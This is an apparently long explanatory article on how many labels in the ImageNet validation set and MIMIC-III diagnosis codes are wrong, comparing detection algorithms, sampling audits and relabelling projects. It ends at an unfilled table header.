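A flagged image was 2.6 times as likely to have a faulty label as an unflagged one, so the flags are useful. But the algorithm left 89% of the images unflagged, and about 16% of those had faulty labels, which is about 14% of the whole validation set. Adding the 6% that the workers had confirmed gives the estimate of about 20%. If the experts' stricter verdicts replace the workers' for the flagged images too, the total is just under 19%.

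More than half of the faults among the unflagged images are incomplete labels. Later counts, such as the 12% by Volkov and colleagues, exclude these. The experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9% if only wrong labels are counted.

The workers mostly agreed with the experts about which flagged labels were wrong, but they were too ready to accept the algorithm's alternative. For one image labeled "tick", they chose the algorithm's suggestion, "scorpion". The animal is a camel spider, which belongs to a different order of arachnids. The workers could have chosen "neither", but rejecting both a wrong label and a plausible replacement takes some knowledge.

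### Why the algorithm missed so much

By the experts' figures, the flagged images contain only about a quarter of ImageNet's faulty labels. Confident learning found 86–88% of the artificial errors in CIFAR-10, where a similar share of labels was faulty. Some drop was to be expected, because the artificial errors were easier to find and because ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of which overlap, while CIFAR-10 has ten distinct ones.

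Confident learning, like a transition matrix, assumes that label noise depends only on the true class and not on the individual image. The artificial errors satisfied this assumption because the researchers switched labels without regard to the images. Human errors probably cluster on difficult images, where the model's confidence is also low. Such images, like the ninth photograph in the example, often fall below every threshold and are not counted. When the algorithm scales up each row to account for the missing images, it treats them as if they had the same error rate as the clear ones.

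A worse problem is that the method can find labels that stand out from the rest of their class, but not an error that most of the class shares. For example, most of the ImageNet images labeled "black-footed ferret" show pet ferrets. A model trained on these labels will learn to call pet ferrets black-footed ferrets, and its confident predictions will match the wrong labels. Cross-validation doesn't help, since the error is in every part of the data.

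Northcutt and colleagues found that the algorithm also wrongly flagged images that show only part of an object, such as a close-up of an antique sewing machine, and images taken from unusual viewpoints. One correctly labelled picture of an aeroplane shows the runway from inside the cockpit, with only a bit of the nose visible.

Overlapping classes produce flags that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. In ImageNet's training set, the largest off-diagonal cell of the confident joint holds 645 images labelled "projectile" that the model classifies as missiles. The second largest holds 539 labelled "tub" that it classifies as bathtubs, and another holds 433 labelled "missile" that it classifies as projectiles. The MIT lecture notes *Label Errors and Confident Learning* put the number of "label issues" in ImageNet at over 100,000. This should not be read as a count of wrong labels, because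 when Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 random flagged training images in 2019, 58% had a real problem, and they counted overlapping classes and images with several objects as problems.

Other algorithms avoid the extra computation of cross-validation. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) found that most methods besides confident learning do better with predictions from a model that was trained on the examples. Li and colleagues even use a model that has memorised its wrong labels. For each example, they calculate which of the model's parameters would have to change to fit the label better, ignoring how large the changes are. Fitting a cat labelled "dog" requires a different pattern of changes from fitting a real dog, and relabelling it "cat" makes the pattern look normal. The method separates right from wrong labels about as well as confident learning, with roughly a hundredth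 of the computation. It still undercounts errors, and in tests on CIFAR-10 its estimated error rate was 54–96% of the true rate.

### Auditing a random sample

If the aim is to estimate the error rate and not to find the errors, an auditor can do without an algorithm and check a random sample. For a sample of n labels with a share p of errors, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

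Suppose an expert checks 400 ImageNet images and finds 48 wrong labels, or 12%. The margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 9% and 15%. The margin would be 2.3 points at an error rate of 6%, and 3.9 points at 20%. A sample of 400 is enough to tell these three estimates apart if everyone uses the same definition of an error. One reviewer working at the experts' pace of 67 seconds per image would need about seven and a half hours. The workers who checked ImageNet's flagged images spent about 38 hours in total, and their result was too low by a factor of three.

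The increase from 6% to 20% came from a sample of this kind, the 1,000 unflagged images. But sampling finds few errors to correct, 48 here compared with the 2,916 that the algorithm and the workers found. With fewer than one image for every two classes, it also shows almost nothing about individual classes.

The formula holds only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. If the auditor recalculates the margin after every image and stops when the result looks good, the interval will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to stop at a misleading result. A confidence sequence solves this problem by producing a new interval after each check. There is a 95% probability that all of these intervals contain the true rate, so the auditor can stop at any point.

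*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a sequence from imaginary bets. For each candidate error rate, say 5%, one gambler bets that the true rate is higher. In the simplest version, each wrong label multiplies the gambler's money by 1.95 and each correct one by 0.95. If the true rate is 5%, the game is fair, since 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 44 is at most 1 in 44, however long the gambler plays. If the money reaches that level, the auditor rejects 5% as too low. A second gambler bets that the rate is lower, and the candidate rates that neither bet rejects form the interval. Together, the two bets have at most a 4.5% chance of wrongly rejecting the true rate, which gives 95.5% confidence.

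Lin and colleagues also choose which labels to check. They sort the data into groups, for example by recorded label, and predict each group's error rate from the checks so far. Then they sample more heavily from large groups with uncertain error rates, and use weights to correct for the uneven sampling. Poor predictions make the audit slower but do not invalidate the interval.

They tested this on data that people had already corrected, revealing the corrected labels one at a time. One dataset holds 33,403 wildlife records from camera traps in Kenya, where landowners are paid according to species diversity. Wrong labels had inflated the diversity score from 4.94 to 8.16. Another holds the 30,908 images in Volkov and colleagues' relabelled ImageNet that have exactly one original and one corrected label, with an error rate of 8.09%. The table gives the number of checks needed for a margin of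 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. For methods that allow early stopping, this number is the median of 100 runs.

| Method | Kenya | ImageNet | Auditor can stop at any time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues, targeted checks | 603 | 1,394 | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues, random checks | 814 | 1,539 | Yes |
| Older confidence sequence | 4,021 | 2,216 | Yes |
| Serfling's inequality | 4,154 | 4,112 | No |
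| Plain sample, usual formula | 1,481 | 748 | No |

Serfling's inequality gives a guaranteed margin of error for a sample of fixed size, whereas the usual formula gives an approximate one. The comparison also favored the plain sample, because Lin and colleagues calculated its size from the true error rate, which an auditor would not know. Even so, the plain sample requires the fewest label checks for ImageNet if the auditor is willing to fix its size beforehand.

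Targeting saved 26% of the checks on the Kenyan data but only 9% on ImageNet. This is probably because the ImageNet images fall into 964 groups, compared with 46 for the Kenyan records, so 1,394 checks on ImageNet average fewer than two per group, too few to learn where the errors are. Broader groups might work better. For CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues grouped the images partly by whether two other annotators had supported the label, and needed 790 checks. An auditor of ImageNet could similarly group images by whether confident learning had flagged them, and sample the groups at different rates.

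## Relabelling ImageNet by hand, and why the error counts differ

A random sample can be used to estimate how many labels are wrong, but replacing the wrong ones requires spending much more time looking at the images. Two groups have published new labels for ImageNet's whole validation set. Beyer and colleagues released ReaL ("Reassessed Labels") in 2020, and Volkov and colleagues released ReImageNet in August 2026.

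According to ReImageNet, about 12% of the original labels are wrong. ReaL implies nearly 16%, and the 2021 expert review found about 20%. Much of the difference comes from how each defines an error, but ReImageNet and ReaL also disagree about thousands of individual images.

### ReaL's shortlists

ImageNet's original workers saw one proposed label at a time. Beyer and colleagues wanted their raters to compare several, but 1,000 classes are too many to choose from at once, so they used image classifiers to produce a shortlist for each photograph.

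The researchers started with 19 models that differed in design and training data. Each image's shortlist of candidate labels contained its original label and every model's top prediction. Because many photographs show several objects, the shortlist also included any label whose score for that image was among a model's 150,000 highest across the dataset, or about three per image. This produced an average of 13 candidates per image, which the researchers considered too many.

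To shorten the lists, they had five computer vision experts label 256 images, then searched subsets of the 19 models for the one with the highest share of correct proposals that still covered at least 97% of the experts' labels. The best subset had six models. It covered 97.1% of the experts' labels, and 28.3% of its proposals were correct. The average shortlist fell to 7.4 candidates.

If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without showing the image to anyone. That left 24,889 images, about half the set, for people to check. Like confident learning, this shortcut can't catch an error that the models have learned, such as the pet ferrets labelled "black-footed ferret".

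Five crowdworkers judged each remaining image, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" to up to eight candidate labels at a time. "Yes" meant they were 95% sure the object was there, and "no" meant they were 95% sure it wasn't. The researchers split longer shortlists into separate tasks along WordNet's hierarchy, which made 37,988 tasks in total.

### Combining five opinions

The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote, which Beyer and colleagues tested against the experts' labels. Of the labels that a majority accepted, 90.8% were correct, but the vote recovered only 71.8% of the labels the experts had given. The researchers got better results with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which gives more weight to raters who are usually right.

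To find out how reliable the raters are, one needs the correct answers, and to find the correct answers, it helps to know how reliable the raters are. The Dawid-Skene method estimates both by going back and forth:

1. For each proposed label, take the share of "yes" votes as a first guess at the probability that the label is correct.
2. Treating these guesses as the truth, estimate how often each rater says "yes" to correct labels and how often to incorrect ones.
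3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each label is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In an invented example with no "maybe" answers, three lax raters accept the label "quill" for a photograph and two careful raters reject it. The method has estimated that a lax rater accepts 95% of correct labels and 60% of incorrect ones, while a careful rater accepts 90% and 5%. Before anyone votes, the label has a 28% chance of being correct, roughly the share of correct proposals in ReaL.

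If "quill" is correct, the probability of these five votes is 0.95³ × 0.10² = 0.0086. If it is incorrect, the probability is 0.60³ × 0.95² = 0.195. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is therefore

(0.28 × 0.0086) / (0.28 × 0.0086 + 0.72 × 0.195) = 0.017

So the label has less than a 2% chance of being correct, even though the majority accepted it.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the raters make their mistakes independently. If all five mistake a pet ferret for a black-footed ferret, the method will rate them as reliable, and adding more raters of the same kind won't help. Kisel and colleagues found this problem when they compared their expert's labels with those of Mechanical Turk workers. They concluded that one expert is worth any number of such workers when labels must be highly accurate.

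Beyer and colleagues knew that animals were a weak point, so when an image's original label was an animal, they counted that label as the vote of a sixth, "virtual" rater. They did this because they thought the label indirectly reflected expert opinion from the websites behind it. The extra vote also made wrong animal labels harder to overturn, and ecologists working with Luccioni and Rolnick later found that such errors were common. Beyer's group judged ReaL to be about as good as the original labels for classes that only specialists can tell apart, and much better for the rest.

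The process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. For the other 3,163 images, no candidate had enough support, and the researchers discarded them.

### A smaller set and a 400-page guide

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, covered fewer images but relied on people who knew the classes well. Three of the researchers spent three months marking 182,597 top predictions from 72 models as correct or incorrect. The predictions covered 20,000 validation images and a similar number from ImageNetV2, a newer test set built in the same way. The group also wrote a 400-page guide to the differences between classes and asked a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience about the hardest breeds.

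Shankar and colleagues found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation images. They were lenient about unclear images, pointing out that "seashore" could also be right for a photograph labelled "lakeshore" that doesn't show whether the water is a lake or the sea.

### How ReImageNet's annotators worked

Volkov and colleagues had people relabel every image from scratch. They recruited and trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50, including geology specialists, dog enthusiasts and car buffs, but no zoologists. One lead annotator stayed for the whole project, while the number of others varied.

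The training covered the class overlaps that the group had already documented, and then trainees practised on difficult classes. They had to learn, for instance, that not every camera is a reflex camera. The researchers reviewed the practice work, and annotators who fell short got feedback and more practice before starting on real images.

The researchers divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes so that annotators wouldn't have to keep them all in mind. The median group had seven classes, and the largest, birds, had 59. They based the groups on WordNet's hierarchy but had to revise them substantially by hand, because WordNet often grouped classes that had little in common.

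Before labelling a group of classes, annotators browsed the photographs in each class and wrote a working definition from them. They consulted Wikipedia and iNaturalist, a website with expert-checked wildlife photographs, and discussed difficult cases with the researchers in a group chat. If a class name didn't match the pictures, they could propose a new one. This reverses the original procedure, which started from WordNet's definition.

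The annotators then drew a box around each object and gave it one or more labels. A wool cardigan gets both "cardigan" and "wool", which are separate ImageNet classes. For an agaric, a type of mushroom, annotators only had to choose "agaric", and the software added "mushroom". For near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook", they always chose the same one, and the scoring accepts either.

Annotators saw suggestions from two models, which they could ignore. An object detector proposed up to five boxes, and OpenCLIP, which Kisel and colleagues had used to examine ImageNet's classes, supplied its 20 most likely classes with example pictures. Annotators could also mark an object as "not sure" or an image as containing no ImageNet class. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and compared the results.

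The researchers had expected that they could write reliable guidelines in advance, but the comparisons and the group chat kept revealing cases they hadn't thought of. At first, annotators were supposed to label every visible object. They ended up zooming in on things a few dozen pixels wide, such as a sock in a picture of a fountain, and the labels came to depend on how hard each person had looked. The researchers then changed the rule to count only objects that stand out on first viewing.

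They also introduced tags for recurring labelling questions. A toy gun or a drawing of a cat gets the tag "rendition", and a television visible only in a mirror gets "reflection". Another tag marks objects that can be identified only by reading text in the image. Annotators draw one box around five or more objects of the same class and tag it "crowd". A "dominant" tag marks whatever people notice immediately, which may be small, like a hockey puck.

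Because the rules had changed along the way, the annotators are now checking the images a second time. They see suggestions from newer models that handle both text and images, with boxes drawn by a separate model. An earlier test gave the group reason to take such suggestions seriously. When annotators rechecked difficult images on which the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from theirs, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half the cases and rejected it in the rest. Volkov and colleagues expect the second pass to make only minor changes to the published results.

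### What they found

| ReImageNet's verdict on the original label | Images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, and the only label that applies | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Correct but incomplete | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Wrong, and one other label applies | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Wrong, and several other labels apply | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| Wrong, and no ImageNet class applies | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows total 6,036 wrong labels, or 12.1% of the 50,000 images, which matches the "about 12%" that Volkov and colleagues report. Nearly a third of these labels have no correct replacement among ImageNet's classes, so either their images must be left out of scoring or the class list must change.

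A third of the images (33.3%) have several labels. About half of those have exactly two, while 970 images have six or more.

Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels have weaknesses. All the annotators come from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece or Latvia, and may misjudge unfamiliar objects such as an abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. They also aren't wildlife experts, and looking up a species online is less reliable than knowing it well. The shared table of definitions keeps the labels consistent, but if a definition is wrong, the labels of all the images that depend on it are wrong too.

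Some images don't contain enough information for anyone to be certain of the right label. One shows white cream on a face, and another shows it on a woman in a bikini. The annotators decided from the background that the first was face paint and the second sunscreen, but called this an educated guess.

The suggestions may also have influenced the annotators. This could skew comparisons between models, because a model may do better on labels chosen with help from similar models. The project also covered only the validation set. Its definitions describe the photographs in that set and may not suit training classes with different contents, such as "canoe".

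### Why the error rates differ

None of the relabelling papers compares its error rate with the others on a common definition, so the percentages below are calculated from their published counts. The figures for Shankar and colleagues and for the 10,000 images that Tsipras and colleagues relabelled in 2020 rely on a recount by Volkov and colleagues. Images without any accepted label count as wrong throughout.

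| Relabelling | Images | Wrong labels | Wrong or incomplete labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 5% | 22% |
| Expert review by Northcutt and colleagues | 1,934 | 9% | 19% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 12% | 43% |
| ReaL | 50,000 | 16% | 28% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 18% | 38% |

The 20% from Northcutt and colleagues belongs in the last column because it includes incomplete labels. Without them, it falls to about 9%. (The table has 19% because it uses the experts' verdicts for all images.) The 20% is not comparable with ReImageNet's 12%, which would be 43% if it included incomplete labels.

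The last column mostly reflects how hard people looked for additional objects. Northcutt's experts compared the original label with a single alternative, so they could find at most one more label per image. In ReaL, nobody checked half of the images, so those kept their single label, and the raters who checked the rest could accept only labels a model had proposed. ReImageNet's annotators began by labelling everything they could see, and Volkov and colleagues say this is why they found so many images with several labels.

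The differences in the "wrong labels" column are harder to explain. For ReaL, a lot depends on the 3,163 images without a label. Beyer and colleagues report that the original labels are correct for 90.02% of the 46,837 images that do have one, which leaves about 4,674 wrong labels. Adding the 3,163 gives 7,837, or 15.7% of the validation set. (Volkov's recount comes to 15.4%, probably because it treats near-synonyms as the same class.)

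These 3,163 images may still have correct labels. The raters were supposed to say "yes" only if they were 95% sure, and the correct label may not have been on the shortlist. Kisel and colleagues describe the images as ambiguous. Excluding images without a label from both relabellings gives error rates of 10.0% for ReaL and 8.6% for ReImageNet, which narrows the gap from 3.6 percentage points to 1.4.

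*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives a similar explanation for ReaL's higher rate. Guo's own figure for ReImageNet, 11.1%, excludes the 2% of images with a "not sure" annotation. If the labels on those images were all correct, the rate for the full validation set would be 10.8%, and if they were all wrong it would be 13.0%.

The gap between the 2021 experts and ReImageNet is too large to be sampling error, as the margin of error on the 9% is only about 1.4 points. One possible reason is ReImageNet's rule about objects that stand out. If the original label names something small in the background, an expert asked about that label will probably find the object and accept the label, while an annotator who labels only conspicuous objects may leave it out.

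Shankar and colleagues may have found a low error rate because they judged each proposed label separately and accepted alternatives when an image was unclear. They also considered ImageNet's dog labels high quality, since many came from captions by the dogs' owners. Workers in the study by Tsipras and colleagues had to choose one label for each object. When they preferred a similar class, the original label was discarded even if it was right, so the study's 18% error rate is probably too high.

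ReImageNet's 12% error rate also depends on its revised class definitions. Volkov and colleagues changed the definitions of classes such as "ear, spike, capitulum" to fit the pictures in them, so they have no reason to count that label as wrong on a photograph of corn on the cob. The error rate would presumably be higher under WordNet's definitions.

### How often the relabellings agree

In 2024, before ReImageNet existed, Kisel and colleagues compared the published relabellings of the validation set. They found that 33% of the images had identical labels in all the studies that had reviewed them. This figure must count only images reviewed by at least two studies, because the 42.8% with one review can't show any disagreement and would alone push it above 33%. The other 57.2% had more than one review, and the studies agreed on about 58% of those.

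Requiring identical labels is also a strict test, because two studies may both include "desk" but differ on whether to label the keyboard on it. Kisel and colleagues made the test stricter for the 2021 audit by accepting only labels on which all five workers agreed. When the studies' labels did match, they confirmed the original label 94% of the time.

Guo asked a simpler question of ReaL and ReImageNet, namely whether the original label is right. He compared their answers for the 48,912 images without a "not sure" annotation:

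| | Right by ReaL | Wrong by ReaL | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right by ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 | 43,502 |
| Wrong by ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 | 5,410 |
| Total | 41,456 | 7,456 | 48,912 |

ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. Most labels are right by either standard, so chance alone would produce 77% agreement, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.39. Of the labels that are wrong by ReImageNet, 56% are also wrong by ReaL, while 40% of those wrong by ReaL are also wrong by ReImageNet.

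So 6% of the original labels are wrong according to both relabellings, and 20% are wrong according to at least one. These figures are close to the two estimates from 2021, but only by coincidence, because the 20% from 2021 included incomplete labels and this 20% doesn't.

The 2,402 labels that are wrong only according to ReImageNet probably include errors that ReaL's method couldn't find, either because the six models had learned them or because the extra vote preserved an incorrect animal label. The 4,448 that are wrong only according to ReaL must include many labels for images without an accepted label.

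There is some evidence that ReImageNet is more often right when it differs from ReaL. For 3,583 images, ReaL's raters settled on a single label other than the original. Volkov and colleagues used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that they didn't train on ImageNet's labels, to classify these images. Its answer matched ReaL's label for 38% of them, and matched a ReImageNet label for 58% of those that have one. The comparison favours ReImageNet, though, because its images often have several acceptable labels, which makes them easier to match. Similar models are also supplying suggestions for its verification phase. A fairer test would have specialists judge a sample of the 6,850 disputed labels without knowing which relabelling had rejected them.

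## Diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III

Unlike the people who relabelled ImageNet, who were trying to name what a photograph shows, the hospital staff who assigned MIMIC-III's diagnosis codes were preparing bills. Researchers only later began to use the codes as labels. Most hospital databases also hold records made for purposes other than research because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, vendors design them for reporting, liability and billing.

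The codes often omit conditions recorded in the patient's notes, which is called under-coding. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, reported that the most frequent codes in MIMIC-III are under-coded by up to 35%. The 35% figure is the highest among ten codes and comes from software that read only one section of each discharge summary.

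### From a doctor's note to a training label

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary of the stay. One summary in MIMIC-III lists "HTN, DM, Osteoarthritis, Dyslipidemia" among the diagnoses. A professional coder then reads the patient's record and translates each condition into one of about 14,000 ICD-9 codes. "HTN" stands for hypertension, or high blood pressure, and becomes 401.9, which MIMIC-III stores as 4019. The coder lists one diagnosis as primary and the others as secondary, and the hospital bills from this list. Stays in MIMIC-III average about 16 codes, including procedure codes.

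Researchers who train a model to assign codes usually give it the discharge summary and label each possible code "yes" if it is on the billing list and "no" otherwise. If the coder forgot to list a patient's hypertension, the omission becomes an incorrect "no" label. The researcher can't notice this from the table because, unlike an unrecorded blood test, an omitted code leaves no visible gap, and the patient looks the same as one without the disease.

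Correct codes can still produce wrong labels. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) reconstructed how a benchmark of chest X-rays got its labels from the codes in MIMIC-IV. The benchmark apparently took the labels for all of a patient's X-rays from a single hospital admission, the last one in the patient's file, but only 36.0% of the X-rays came from that admission. Using each X-ray's own admission changed at least one label for 36.8% of the X-rays. The labelling rule also searched the code titles for keywords, so a cancer of any organ counted as lung cancer, and some codes for a family history of a disease counted as the disease.

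### Why a code may be missing or wrong

Coders are not allowed to infer a diagnosis that nobody has written down. If a patient's blood tests point to kidney failure but no doctor mentions it, the coder has to leave it out. The bill then follows the coding rules, but a researcher who uses the codes as labels will wrongly count the patient as not having kidney failure.

For hospital stays, such as those in MIMIC-III, the official US guidelines let coders record a diagnosis that is still "probable" when the patient is discharged. Some patients will therefore have codes for diseases they turned out not to have. Searle and colleagues write that coders are also not allowed to code a diagnosis that a doctor describes as "possible", but the guidelines apply that rule to outpatient care.

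Coders also work under time pressure. *Read, Attend, and Code* (Kim and Ganapathi, 2021) reports that a typical hospital coder gets through 2.5 charts an hour. That leaves 24 minutes per chart to read the test results and several clinicians' notes, many of which are padded with text copied from earlier notes. Searle and colleagues add that coders have to complete a minimum number of cases each day.

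The third influence is money. Many US insurers pay hospitals a fixed amount per case based on its diagnosis-related group, a category of similar cases that the codes determine. *Multi-label natural language processing to identify diagnosis and procedure codes* (2020) notes that coding mistakes can cost a hospital a lot of income. Coders therefore have more reason to look for conditions that affect the payment than to record the rest. Some leave out symptoms and the external causes of injuries, for example, because they are not essential for billing.

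Billing can also lead to too many codes. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, cite research on private Medicare plans, whose payments depend on the diagnoses they report. Patients in these plans had risk scores 6–16% higher than they would have had under traditional Medicare, where most payments do not depend directly on diagnoses. Some errors in MIMIC-III may therefore be unsupported codes rather than omissions, although this research doesn't show that the Boston hospital exaggerated its codes.

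### Searching the summaries for missing codes

Searle and colleagues found only two systematic reviews of coding quality, both of British hospitals. One reported accuracy of 50–98%, and the other reported error rates of 1–45.8%. They also cite a 2005 study of stroke coding as evidence that MIMIC-III is under-coded, although the study was published years before the database. They estimated that having two coders each recode all 52,726 discharge summaries in MIMIC-III would take 115 weeks and cost about $316,000, so they used software instead.

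Their program, MedCAT, looks up medical terms in a dictionary of about 1.6 million concepts and uses the surrounding words to interpret ambiguous ones. It then converts each concept into an ICD-9 code. The researchers ran it on the section that lists the discharge diagnoses, which they found in 48,898 summaries (92%). They limited it to the 400 most common codes, which account for 76% of all the codes the hospital assigned. Comparing MedCAT's codes with the hospital's gave three sets:

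| MedCAT found the code | Hospital assigned the code | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The code is correct |
| Yes | No | The coder missed the condition, or MedCAT made a mistake |
| No | Yes | The condition appears elsewhere in the record, MedCAT missed it, or the code is wrong |

There is no fourth set for conditions that both missed, because finding them would have meant reading all the notes.

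To improve MedCAT, the researchers sampled 4,000 cases from the third set, ten for each code. In 864 of them (21.6%), the diagnosis section mentioned the condition using an abbreviation or phrase that MedCAT had not recognised. They added these terms and retrained the program. On examples held back for testing, 90% of the retrained program's codes were correct, and it found 92% of the codes that the annotators had marked.

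A qualified coder and a doctoral student in medical informatics then checked up to ten of MedCAT's predictions for each code:

| Predictions checked | Number | Correct | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital had assigned the same code | 1,588 | 95.51% | 0.85 |
| Hospital had not assigned the code | 1,580 | 87.91% | 0.80 |

The researchers dropped codes that failed this check. The second row matters most for under-coding because it shows that about one in eight of the apparent omissions in the sample were MedCAT errors. The proportion could be quite different for any particular code, since the sample included as many predictions for a rare code as for a common one.

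### What "up to 35%" means

Searle and colleagues found that 0–35% of occurrences were potentially missing for each of the ten codes the hospital assigned most often. They don't name the code that reaches 35% or define the denominator. For hypertension, the most common code, they report that MedCAT found 3,312 potentially missing occurrences, or 16%, which implies a denominator of about 20,700. MIMIC-III's diagnosis table contains the hypertension code about that many times, so the percentage is evidently relative to the recorded codes, not the true cases.

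On that reading, a rate of 35% means that 35 codes are missing for every 100 recorded, so 26% of true cases (35 / 135) have no code. For hypertension, the share is 14%.

Some of these apparent omissions are probably not errors. MedCAT often found "unspecified septicemia", a bloodstream infection, where the hospital had not assigned that code. Searle and colleagues suspect that coders gave some of these patients a more specific septicemia code, based on details elsewhere in the notes. Similarly, ICD-9 has a combined code for hypertension with chronic kidney disease, and a patient with that code shouldn't also have 401.9, even if the summary lists "HTN".

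Matching text to codes was also a problem in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), which used rules and language models to extract information from 300,720 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV. Doctors who checked a sample judged 97.1% of the extracted discharge diagnoses accurate. The researchers still considered exact one-to-one matching with MIMIC's existing tables unrealistic for most sections of the summaries, because the summaries are free text and the tables contain coded events.

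On the other hand, MedCAT must have missed many real omissions, because it read only the diagnosis section, while the coders had the whole record. Even for the 182 codes that it matched at least once, it found only about 16% of the occurrences the hospital had recorded. For the three most common codes, it found 25–39%. Chronic conditions such as hypertension often appear only in the patient's medical history, so MedCAT could not find those that a coder had overlooked there.

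If MedCAT finds a third of the recorded hypertension cases and is equally good at finding unrecorded ones, the 3,312 it found would be a third of about 9,900 omissions, and 32% of true cases would lack the code instead of 14%. The 32% estimate is too high if many of the 3,312 patients had a combined code. But it could also be too low, because coders are probably less likely to overlook a diagnosis prominent enough for the diagnosis section, in which case MedCAT would find a smaller share of the unrecorded cases. So the study is good evidence that MIMIC-III has missing codes, but it can't establish how many.

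Searle and colleagues also found that longer diagnosis sections had more potentially missing codes, with a correlation of 0.50. They suggest that hurried coders miss more in complicated cases. That is plausible, but a longer section also gives MedCAT more chances to make mistakes.

### Going through the codes by hand

Three groups have since had people check or redo the hospital's coding. Kim and Ganapathi hired two certified coders to code a sample of MIMIC-III summaries. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *MDACE*, had professional coders mark the passages that justified each code. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, had people mark passages that supported the hospital's existing codes in MIMIC-IV, which also has codes from the newer ICD-10.

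| Study | Records | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and Ganapathi | 508 MIMIC-III summaries | Choose codes using only the summary | About 11% overlap with the hospital's codes |
| Cheng and colleagues | 302 MIMIC-III hospital charts | Code the chart from scratch, then look at the hospital's codes | 45.1% of the hospital's codes confirmed |
| Li, Schlegel and colleagues | 150 MIMIC-IV summaries | Find evidence for the hospital's codes | 91.8% of the codes supported |

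The overlap in the first row is the number of codes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is surprisingly low for coders with more than five years' experience, probably in large part because they worked under unusual conditions. They had to pick from a list of 4,075 codes on a purpose-built website. They spent about 30 hours on the task, or seven minutes per summary if each coder spent 30 hours.

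The MDACE coders worked in conditions closer to a hospital's. They read physicians' notes and radiology reports as well as the discharge summary, and could consult the original codes. They coded each chart in ICD-10, which they knew better, then used a standard conversion table to get many of the ICD-9 equivalents.

They confirmed 2,370 of the hospital's 5,250 codes, but the other 2,880 aren't necessarily wrong. A third of those were procedure codes, and 37% of the stays had no surgeon's report in MIMIC-III from which to code an operation. Cheng and colleagues also suspect that changes in the coding guidelines account for some of the unconfirmed codes.

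The coders added 1,044 codes that the hospital had not assigned, or 31% of all the codes they gave. This is the closest thing to an expert estimate of under-coding in MIMIC-III, but it is probably too high, because when a coder chose a slightly different code for the same disease, the hospital's code counted as unconfirmed and the new one as an addition.

Before starting, two coders independently coded the same three charts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.53. For a second team, which coded charts for doctors' fees, it was 0.24, partly because one coder lacked experience. The measure was strict because coders had to mark the same words and choose the same code to agree. In one case, one coder marked "asystole" and the other marked "cardiac arrest" in a different document. This counted as a disagreement, although both terms justify the same code.

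The coders then reviewed each other's work, and a supervisor settled any remaining disagreements. Agreement rose to 0.97 for the first team and 0.96 for the second. These scores cover only three charts and were measured after the coders had resolved their differences, so they don't show how often two coders working alone would agree on the rest. Still, MDACE is useful because it links each code to text that a professional found convincing. *Code Like Humans* (2025) tests an automated coding system on MDACE, partly because of doubts about using the hospital's codes as the correct answers.

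Li, Schlegel and colleagues found support for 2,223 of 2,422 codes. Finding support for a proposed code is much easier than choosing the same code independently, and ImageNet's workers similarly readily accepted the labels they were shown. One annotator with a medical degree did nearly all the annotation, and a second checked some of the codes in 13 summaries.

The researchers attribute most of the 199 unsupported codes to errors by the hospital's coders, but missing documents are another good explanation. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out that coders worked from the full chart, including documents that MIMIC-IV doesn't make public. By far the most common unsupported code records that the patient used to smoke, which staff could easily have noted outside the discharge summary. Such a code may be true of the patient, but a model given only the summary could predict it only by guessing.

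Coders would still disagree somewhat even if they all read the same text and made no mistakes. Shing and colleagues compared two teams' codes for 110 outpatient notes and found an average overlap of 73%. Two clinical coders then reviewed every code and judged 89.8% of one team's and 86.4% of the other's defensible. Removing the other codes raised the overlap only to 77%. Shing and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to coding style, meaning a coder's or hospital's habits about what to code and how much documentation to require. Hospital stays leave more room for such choices, since the MIMIC-IV summaries in the same study averaged 14.5 codes and the outpatient visits 2.3.

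### A perfect model with 65% precision

Researchers usually score coding models by precision, the share of a model's predicted codes that the hospital also assigned, and recall, the share of the hospital's codes that the model predicted. Under-coding lowers the measured precision of a good model, because correct predictions of conditions that the coders left out count as errors.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, but the hospital's coders failed to record it for 70 of them (35%). A perfect model predicts diabetes for all 200. Only 130 of those predictions match a code, so its measured precision is 65%. Its measured recall is 100%, because it found every recorded case.

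| | Recorded as diabetes | Not recorded | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
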